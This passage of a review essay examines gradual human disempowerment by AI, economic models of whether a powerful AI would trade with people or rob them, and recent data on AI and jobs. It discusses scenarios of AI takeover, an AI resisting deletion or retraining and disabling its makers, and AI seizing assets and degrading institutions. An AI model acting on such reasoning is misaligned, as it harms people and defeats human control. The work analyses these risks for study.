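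Kulveit replied in the comments that owners may find it hard to keep their position while technology transforms the economy. His paper uses an example from Beren Millidge, the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that a particular elite can fall, but in this case power passed to other people. A co-author noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. A commenter answered that the same rules would shut out most AI systems, so they favour the few people who are allowed to invest. Both co-authors' points support the claim that most people would lose power much better than the claim that everyone would.

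Kulveit gave a stronger reply about formal power. He pointed out that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. He expects a government's AI to serve the institution in the same way, leaving the people nominally in charge to approve what it proposes. The alternative, he argued, is an AI that obeys a president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both citizens and the state would resist it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I went to war with Parliament and was beheaded. On that reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Davidson replied to Kulveit by asking why leaders who saw such a change coming would not alter the AI's goals. If a president did so and overcame the resistance that Kulveit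 expects, that president would escape disempowerment at everyone else's expense.

Leaders might also give up power knowingly. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a leader accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterward. If some leaders took such deals, others would have to match their short-term gains or fall behind. Cooperation could also fail because the parties couldn't agree on how to divide the gains. Even if researchers knew how to build aligned AI, it might perform so much worse than other AI that competitors wouldn't use it.

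Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AI that does not seek power but serves its users' interests badly. To stay competitive, people have to use systems that return a tiny benefit to them and spend over 99 per cent of the resources on worthless aims. Flattery from AI and new ideologies persuade them that this is acceptable. He found the story more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because millions of AIs could research alignment as it unfolded. They would either make AI more faithful to its users or sabotage the research, which would contradict the assumption that the AI does not seek power.

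The argument that all humans would lose power depends heavily on AI not doing quite what people want, or on leaders choosing short-term gains, but most people could lose power without either. Which of these outcomes occurs makes little difference to the livelihoods of people without capital, because an owner who keeps control of his AI may still be unwilling to support them.

### Would voters act in time?

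Because the process is gradual, Davidson expects people to understand it better as it unfolds and to respond then, with AI to help them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal form of corporation for AI agents, responds similarly to the fear of disempowerment, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and so describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict and organised resistance, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they think is coming.

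This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Mass unemployment would probably provoke strikes, new parties and demands for redistribution long before anyone went hungry. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička claims only that it could change the course of events, without guaranteeing a good outcome.

Timing is the greater difficulty, because voters would have most leverage while their work was still valuable, which is also when they would have least reason to complain. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise more than sixfold before they collapse. Drago and Laine worry that people might recognise the threat and lose their jobs within a single election cycle. Competition between countries could also deter governments from acting, since a country that taxed its AI companies heavily might fall behind. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass AI taxes in advance, while they still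 have an incentive to serve their citizens.

People would find it easier to act in time if they could measure what they were losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that future work track AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, but it focuses on individual users and describes the loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural. A person who uses chatbots with excellent judgement could still lose her job and her influence over the government.

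Davidson suggests a way for voters to use their leverage before they lose it. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and legally require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have their own income and would not need the government to vote them a new payment each year. Kulveit objects that property also depends on the state to enforce it. One of his co-authors adds that theft is worse for people who can't work, because a worker who loses her savings can live on her next wage, while a person who lives entirely on investments may starve.

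## The view that AI would trade with people, and the view that it would take what they have

People who live on property or public support can keep it only if nobody powerful enough to take it chooses to. Suppose an AI, or a group of AIs, became too strong for any police force or army to stop, and gave no weight to what happened to people. Some writers think it would still leave people with property and working courts, because it would gain more from trade or taxes than from robbery, while others expect it to take everything.

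### Roving and stationary bandits

In a 1993 article, the economist Mancur Olson compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit robs a village and moves on, so he takes all he can carry and doesn't care whether the villagers plant next year. A stationary bandit robs the same villagers every year. He gains more by taking only part of the harvest, since nobody would grow a crop if he were going to take all of it, and he has a reason to keep other bandits away. Olson called this stake in the victims' output an encompassing interest.

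In an invented example, people produce 100(1 − t) a year when a ruler takes a share t of their output.

| Share taken | Output | Ruler's income | Left for the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best by taking half, which brings him 25 a year and leaves the people 25. If they needed 30 to stay alive, he could leave them that much by taking about 45 per cent, and he would lose only about 0.2 a year. He may even gain by paying for their institutions. If spending 5 a year on courts and roads raised output to 140(1 − t), he would collect 35 by taking half, or 30 after that spending, and the people would have 35 instead of 25.

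All this assumes that the land yields nothing without the people. If an AI could get 40 a year by covering the fields with solar panels and data centres, it would gain 15 a year by removing the people who now bring it 25. It might kill them or drive them onto worse land. Its self-interest protects people only while they bring it more than it could get from their land and energy without them.

### A model of trade and theft

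In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to an AI far more capable than any person. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. Thompson gives people a weaker position in each of four cases.

| Situation | What people can do | When the AI holds back |
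|---|---|---|
| A government can punish the AI | Punish a theft or let it pass | It buys zinc if punishing a theft would cost people less than the theft itself |
| The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals | Stay, or flee to a rival's territory | It takes only part of the zinc if it is patient |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | Nothing | It taxes people if it is patient |
| The AI has a single chance to take zinc | Produce a surplus, or only what they need themselves | It pays in advance if it is patient |

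In the two middle cases, the AI takes only part of the output each year if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets by taking everything this year, T is what it gets each year by taking only part, and s is what it gets in each later year if it has already robbed people. Its patience, δ, is the value it now puts on one unit received next year. In the example of the ruler, people who expect to lose half of their output produce 50. If he took it all and they then stopped producing, S would be 50, T would be 25 and s would be 0, so he would take only half each year as long as δ was at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI to be more patient than a human ruler, since it could keep backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan.

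In the last case, people protect themselves by having little to steal. They produce only enough zinc for their own use and offer to make more if the AI pays first. Suppose the extra zinc would be worth 10 to the AI, and it could get 8 by leaving people alone and using its effort elsewhere. It accepts the offer if it values a unit received later at 0.8 or more of a unit received now. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's research into how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits. He presents it as the bleakest of the four cases, although in his model people do better when the AI pays them in advance than when it taxes them.

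Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But the AI he considers never has the option of removing people and using their land and energy itself. He assumes comparative advantage would still make people's output worth having.

A ruler's patience protects people if the ruler needs their output, but it can put them in more danger if the ruler would rather have their land and is able to remove them. An extra 15 a year forever is worth 150 now to an AI with a δ of 0.9, but only 30 to one with a δ of 0.5. If either AI would lose 100 by fighting a war to remove people, only the more patient one would start it.

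The threat to withhold zinc works only if people act together, because anyone who secretly produced a surplus would give the AI something to steal. A strong enough AI could also defeat the threat by forcing people to work. Thompson compares such an AI to a slave-owner who provides food, healthcare and schooling only to the extent that they raise output. That could keep people well above subsistence, but they would have no meaningful choice.

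He also suggests that an AI might limit its own power, as some rulers have, by promising a fixed tax or a fair hearing before it took anything, because people invest more when they feel secure. Nobody could hold the AI to such a promise, so people could rely on it only as long as the AI wanted their future output.

### Giving AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that present law would give capable AI systems little reason to be patient, because they would expect to be switched off soon. An AI system is the property of the company that made it. If, for example, it shares 40 per cent of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the company will want to delete or retrain it, and will have the legal right to do so. An AI with long-term plans of its own would then have a reason to resist,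 and to disable anyone who might help the company.

Salib and Goldstein describe the conflict as a game with these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and each gets 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

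Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to destroy it. Promising never to switch it off would not help either, because people would lose something by keeping the promise and gain nothing, so the AI would expect them to break it. The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because if one side broke it successfully, no court would be left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make enforceable contracts, own property, and sue anyone who damages them or their property. Corporations already have such rights. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the bargain because it was small. In their model, each side gains 3 units from every exchange. Attacking could win a side 5,000 units but would end the trade, and after 1,667 exchanges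 each side has gained more than that.

They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange were worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000, and the AI would still gain more by attacking. The figures are arbitrary, and larger gains from trade could reverse this result, but their argument, like Thompson's, depends on how patient the AI is.

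It also depends on trust, because even with these rights, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, getting 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would show AI systems that people intended to cooperate. They cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other, and an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These studies are fair evidence that trade can discourage violence between groups of people, but they provide little evidence about how a party that could win a war almost without loss would act.

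They accept that their proposal would fail in that situation. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent by fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that. An AI that was certain to win without destroying anything could expect 100 per cent, so it would have no reason to bargain.

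The proposal could also fail with a weaker AI if people had nothing to sell it. If the AI was short of computer chips, which people don't need to stay alive, it might still pay them to maintain its servers. If it was short of energy, people would be using energy it needed, and Salib and Goldstein think it would then seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The invented example of the solar panels is similar, but there the AI and people both need land.

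Rights might also let an AI use its money to become overwhelmingly powerful. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would also require AI systems to report how they used their computing power. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or the right to trade. These penalties would work only while courts could still enforce them, so regulators would have to catch violations early.

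### Would robbing people frighten other AIs?

Assadi also wants AI systems to own property, but he doesn't assume that they would need anything from people. In *The case for AI property rights*, a blog post last edited in January 2026, he argues that AIs would have a reason not to rob people even if human work were worthless and people lived entirely on rent and dividends. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

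Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. His example is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories in Russia between 1918 and 1921. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also in a civil war, so confiscation can't account for all of the decline.

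The Alaskan case differs from the one he is arguing about, because Alaskans resemble other Americans, work, and could fight back. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested that AIs could draw an obvious line by respecting the property only of those who still produced something useful. Assadi replied that the AIs would expect to end up on the wrong side of that line. He imagined three generations of AI, A, B and C, each more capable than the last. The A systems might still be useful when people were not, but one day they too would be obsolete and living on their savings. If they had helped establish that those who were no longer useful could be robbed, the B and C systems could rob them.

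This gives people some protection if new AI systems keep overtaking old ones and the old ones keep their property, but much less if an AI can upgrade itself and stay useful. Assadi asked why people could not upgrade themselves too. Filan thought this would probably be harder, since engineers can inspect and alter an AI in ways they can't with a brain.

In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that when robots are far more capable than people, people will be like someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so they should care most about whether the country's inhabitants obey the law and respect property. Hanson thought people could live well for a long time if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves. But a retiree can choose among many countries and leave if the laws change, and people living among robots might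 not have those options.

Assadi gives two further reasons for AI property rights. The first is that AIs without rights would share a grievance, and he points out that slave revolts have led to massacres of free people. The second is that companies would have to let their AIs earn wages, and could recover training costs only if the AIs chose to repay them. This would give companies a commercial reason to make AIs that shared their aims. Companies might instead decide not to build systems that could refuse to pay.

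He accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes far stronger than everyone else, because there would be no other AIs for it to alarm. This could happen if AI began improving its own software, with each improvement quickly leading to the next. Assadi put the chance of this at 5 to 10 per cent, and called the data behind such estimates extremely noisy.

### Property for AIs and none for people

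The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject Hanson's condition that one law would cover everybody. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book about the danger of superhuman AI, they argue that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will rob his neighbours. Two AIs could similarly agree to leave each other's possessions alone without pretending that most of the Earth belonged to people who couldn't defend it.

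Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. One can predict that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power, even without knowing how the arrangement would end. In their view, human ownership of a world full of much more capable AIs would be just as unstable.

In Assadi's argument, AIs spare people because they can't be sure how other AIs will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have better ways of predicting each other's behavior. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that each could verify the other's honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. People could not join in, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one meant to cheat them.

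Assadi doubts that these methods would work so well. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which even their makers struggle to interpret, and an AI that helped build a shared enforcer could hide a flaw in it. He is right that AIs might never trust each other completely, but they would only need to believe that an AI that robbed people was not much more likely to rob other AIs.

The hen and the mice can't show what AIs would believe, since neither can sign a contract or own shares. The treatment of conquered peoples is closer evidence. In Assadi's view, the removal of the Cherokee and other tribes from their lands under US President Andrew Jackson was a damaging mistake, because it broke treaties, made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. But all this damage came from relations with other Native Americans. Settlers did not stop investing for fear that the government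 would take their farms next. The case supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the main point, that a society can keep property secure for its members while taking it from outsiders.

Assadi's most difficult case is Tasmania, which he calls the most plausible example of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had far simpler technology than the Europeans who arrived around 1800. According to Assadi, the Europeans found no Tasmanian authorities they could negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians in a short colonial war and deported most of the survivors, many of whom died in exile. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians still live on the island.

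None of the protections in this section's arguments for trade applied to the Tasmanians. The settlers wanted their land and could run an economy without them, so they had no encompassing interest in what the Tasmanians produced. The two groups shared no courts, and the settlers could rob the Tasmanians without threatening their own property titles.

Assadi infers that AIs would be most dangerous if a separate and very powerful society of them suddenly confronted people. He expects AI to develop gradually, in companies and markets where people and AIs depend on the same contracts. He draws a comparison with Amazon, which is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't rob him.

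That comparison leaves out the government, which would punish Amazon if it did. Gradual development would help in another way, because an AI that had used human courts for decades would lose something if they collapsed. But the AI could also rewrite the rules slowly, keeping the courts and contracts while dropping the protections for people. Seizing property in small steps might alarm other AIs less than seizing it all at once.

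Conquerors have often stopped short of taking everything. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, and that even the Mongols and the Spanish conquistadors left conquered peoples some of their property. For livelihoods, it matters who kept the property, because a conqueror can leave a prince his estates while the people who work them go hungry.

### Weakening people on purpose

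An AI that let people live might still make them less able to produce, bargain or resist. Depending on its motives, it could do so by seizing what they own, blocking their alternatives to dealing with it, or weakening the institutions that make them productive.

| What the AI does | Example | Motive that most favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Seizes assets | It cancels people's titles to land and power stations | Gain |
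| Blocks outside options | It stops people from moving to a rival's territory or trading there | Dependence |
| Degrades institutions | It closes engineering schools and lets courts stop hearing people's claims | Removal of a rival |

The simplest reason for an AI to seize an asset, such as a field or a power station, is that it could make more from the asset than it could collect from the owners. An AI that saw people as a threat might also seize a few important assets, such as data centres, to stop them from building a competing AI. It could do this without taking their houses and farms.

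Blocking people's outside options makes them dependent, and it can also raise a ruler's income. Suppose people in the earlier example could move to a rival's territory where they would keep 64. To prevent them from leaving, the local ruler would have to lower its share to a fifth. They would produce 80, keep 64 and hand over 16. If the ruler closed the border, it could go back to taking half. Its income would rise by 9, from 16 to 25, while theirs would fall by 39, from 64 to 25. Two rivals could achieve the same result by agreeing not to admit each other's people.

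The estate owner in the earlier example could do this on a small scale by buying the neighbouring estate. The woman would keep the same cottage and income, but she could no longer threaten to leave. An AI would gain from such dependence only if it wanted something that people could refuse, such as work, votes or permission to build.

Degrading schools, courts or markets is a poor way for a ruler to make money from people, because it shrinks what they produce. If output fell by half at every tax rate, the most the ruler could collect each year would fall from 25 to 12.5. The ruler could still gain from doing this if educated and well-organised people might overthrow him. With a 1 in 10 chance of losing power each year, a ruler who collects 25 a year can expect about 250 in all. If ruining the schools halved both the income and the yearly risk, he could expect the same total, from 12.5 a year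 over an average of 20 years. If it halved the income but cut the risk by more than half, he could expect a larger total.

A ruler with this motive could keep primary schools, clinics and food markets, which make people productive without making them dangerous, and close the places where people learn to build weapons or rival AI. It might also let courts settle disputes between neighbours but not hear claims against itself. People under such a ruler could be fairly prosperous and still have no way to change how it treated them.

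The AI could also degrade institutions to make people depend on it. Farmers who can buy seed and tools from many sellers can refuse a bad offer from any of them. If the AI closed the market and supplied everything itself, it could stop deliveries to a village that disobeyed. Unlike when institutions decline because nobody finds them worth maintaining, the AI would have a reason to keep blocking repairs even if people paid for them.

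People who controlled an obedient AI could have all the same motives, since Olson's bandits were human. A head of government might close a university because its students organised protests, and the head of a company might buy up land because tenants with nowhere else to go pay more. Unlike the AI in Thompson's model, such people might feel sympathy for their victims. They might also enjoy being obeyed, and because they are mortal, they might care less about what their subjects will produce in fifty years.

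Property rights would do little to restrain an AI that wants only what its controller wants. Salib and Goldstein's proposal works by offering an AI something for itself, and this AI would have no separate interest to protect. Salib and Goldstein note that if two hostile groups each had an AI that served it faithfully, the AIs would be in conflict too. People caught between the groups might benefit if both sides competed to attract them, as in Thompson's case of rival AIs. But if neither side needed their work, each might see them mainly as people who could help the other side.

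## What the evidence on jobs shows so far

There is no sign yet that AI is causing a general loss of jobs in the United States, where most of the research comes from. American employers added 861,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026), and unemployment in October was 4.1 per cent. Unemployment is low partly because the government has restricted immigration and many older people are retiring, which leaves fewer workers. Some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. Young people looking for a first office job have had a harder time, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

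### Young workers in exposed jobs

The largest body of evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, as rated by GPT-4.

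Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Relative to starting levels, their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than in the others. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth by about 4 per cent.

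The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers who already had such jobs became less likely to leave them, which suggests that firms weren't dismissing them to make room for AI. But a study of California that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so slower hiring may not fully explain the gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on how people use its chatbot, Claude. Some users hand over a whole task, while others want help with work they still do themselves. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over, and this link was weaker among older workers. This is the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the gap, since there is no obvious reason why a general slowdown would hit young workers hardest in those occupations.

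Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss three weaknesses in their study. One is that exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In another sample of firms it shrank to 6, which could be due to chance. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the comparison may also remove part of AI's own effect.

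Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, their employment of young workers had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, so the boom doesn't explain the other 17 or so.

The most serious weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and those 2 points could be due to chance. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the 19 per cent figure applies to these firms and may overstate the national change. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain,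 so the evidence that there was a fall is stronger than the evidence for its size.

### Interest rates and remote work

Critics proposed other causes soon after Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results in August 2025. Economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). The American central bank began raising rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from hiring. But the jobs most affected by high rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The 18-point gap almost stayed the same after adjusting for interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, and those responses came mainly from industries that make goods.

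Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. Beginners who rarely meet experienced colleagues may learn more slowly, which would make firms that work from home less keen to hire them. Many jobs that people can do from home are also among the most exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler found in 2026 that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on ADP's records and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. In their main comparison of occupations, allowing for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15.

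Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and classed people as junior by their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and age. The payroll study also found the gap in occupations that people can't do from home, including some that are highly exposed to AI, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Remote work probably explains some of the gap, but it can't easily explain why a bank would hire fewer young tellers.

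### A gap can open while employment grows

A relative gap of 19 per cent does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. In an invented economy of 1,000 workers, the same comparison gives these results in two different situations:

| | At the start | If hiring shifts | If work shrinks everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Young workers in other jobs | 50 | 55 | 40 |
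| Older workers | 900 | 950 | 720 |
| Total employment | 1,000 | 1,050 | 800 |
| Relative gap among the young | – | 18% | 0% |

If hiring shifts, five young people who would have become programmers might become electricians instead. Nobody is out of work and total employment grows by 5 per cent, but the gap between the two groups is 18 per cent because each of the five is both a loss to one group and a gain to the other. Something similar happened at ADP's clients, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent.

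The last column matters more for the fear that wages will fall below subsistence. In it, a fifth of all jobs disappear, but the gap between the two groups is zero because both shrink equally. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* explains that many of the best-known studies sort occupations by exposure and compare how they fare. That method is good at detecting an early effect on particular workers, but it would miss a collapse that affected everyone equally.

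Comparing occupations can also miss job gains elsewhere. A firm that automates its invoices needs fewer clerks, but if its costs fall and its sales grow, it may hire more drivers and salespeople. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that between 2010 and 2023, employers' demand for labour fell in tasks more exposed to AI. A comparison between occupations cannot separate this direct replacement from the indirect shifts it causes, so they built a model to do so. Their data end just as generative AI was spreading.

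### Graduates in the summer of 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined whether new graduates had ended up without work. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is normally nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers.

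Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. The rate followed its usual seasonal pattern and did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without a degree. Official figures leave out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points but still showed no significant increase in 2026. They also found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that offer more remote work, which gives the remote-work explanation some support.

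This is reassuring but not conclusive. The survey reaches few people in any narrow group, so it could miss a moderate rise in unemployment, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it too noisy to check their own results by age and occupation. The unemployment rate also doesn't measure the quality of the jobs people find. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a café counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures and as part of the gap in ADP's. Both studies can therefore be right, but the pay in jobs like hers matters more for livelihoods than either number.

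### Job advertisements around the world

Outside the United States, the broadest evidence comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *How Is Labor Demand Changing as AI Improves?*, which covers more than 700 million online job advertisements in 110 economies. According to SunStar's *IMF*, a newspaper summary of the paper, job advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 6 per cent on average relative to less exposed ones, and by nearly 10 per cent towards the end of the period. The fall was larger in rich countries and too small to distinguish from chance in the poorest. The fall was about 9.5 per cent in exposed occupations where AI does little to help workers, and 4.7 per cent where it helps them more.

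A related IMF study used 40 million job advertisements from 19 Asian economies up to April 2026. It compared occupations within the same country, industry and month and allowed for remote work, according to The Indian Express' *IMF data shows hiring trends across Asia fell 10% in AI-exposed roles* (2026). It also found that advertising for AI-exposed occupations fell by nearly 10 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Advertising for the two groups had moved together before ChatGPT's release, which makes it more likely that AI contributed to the later difference.

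In both IMF studies, the fall stopped growing around the time AI could complete tasks that take a person about an hour, although AI can now complete some that take a day. This may be because employers still need people to direct and check the work. It may also be because most employers have barely started using AI, since only about 6 per cent of the Asian firms asked for AI skills in their job advertisements. In that case, the fall could resume as more firms adopt AI.

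American data show no such levelling. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a World Bank study by Liu, Wang and Yu, uses 285 million American job advertisements to compare occupations that were equally exposed to AI but differed in how easily it could replace the worker. Advertising for the more replaceable occupations fell by 6 per cent in the first year after ChatGPT's release and by 18 per cent by the third. Part of the difference from the IMF's results is to be expected, because the World Bank team tried to isolate replacement and looked only at a rich country. The ADP gap was still widening in mid-2026, so it is too early to conclude that the effect has stopped growing.

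Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of jobs. An employer may fill a post without advertising it or advertise one it never fills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post vacancies they are less serious about filling. Even a lasting 10 per cent fall in hiring reduces employment only gradually, because most people stay in their jobs from one year to the next.

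American regions with high demand for AI skills had 3.6 per cent lower employment in AI-vulnerable occupations after five years than regions with less demand, according to the IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026). The paper was published in January 2026, so the five years must have begun before ChatGPT was released, and part of the difference probably comes from older kinds of AI or from other changes in those regions.

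### Wages and the labour share

Researchers have found much less effect on pay than on hiring. In ADP's records, base pay changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations. UDN's *AI衝擊亞洲就業市場 IMF：相關職缺需求降1成* quotes IMF economist Divya Kirti as saying the Fund's research had found no clear evidence of an effect on wages.

Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ran a more precise test by linking surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their time, which helps explain this result. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems could work through long tasks on their own.

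A change in demand for workers can also be hard to see in pay data. Suppose an office employs five senior people at $100,000 and five juniors at $50,000, an average of $75,000. If two juniors leave and the office doesn't replace them, average pay rises to about $81,000 although nobody has had a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, while starting pay for young workers had no clear relation to exposure. Their data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the most exposed occupations. Employers also rarely cut existing employees' pay, so if some kinds of work became less valuable, this would probably affect hiring first.

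Overall, American pay is not keeping up well with prices. AskTraders' *US Jobs Report Preview* (2026) reports that average hourly earnings in October were 3.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, while Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) gives an inflation rate of 3.8 per cent. An hour's pay therefore bought about 0.7 per cent less than a year before. Other measures are more favourable. EconoTimes' *U.S. Jobs Rose in October as Real Average Hourly Earnings Held Steady* (2026) reports no change in real hourly earnings during October, and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) cites ADP figures for November in which base pay rose 3.3 per cent and gross pay 4.8 per cent. High inflation is enough to explain the drop, and nothing in these figures links it to AI.

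None of these studies measures labour's share of income. Capital's share of American income is unusually high by the measure Trammell and Patel cite, as one would expect if machines were starting to replace people. But labour's share had been gradually falling for about two decades before ChatGPT. Total wages can rise even while labour's share falls, if output grows fast enough.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

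Newspapers often report how many job cuts employers attribute to AI. The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of these, or about 21 per cent, according to the German market report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026).

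The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI changes too much from month to month to measure what AI can do. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Part of the jump may come from one company, Procter & Gamble, which said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790.

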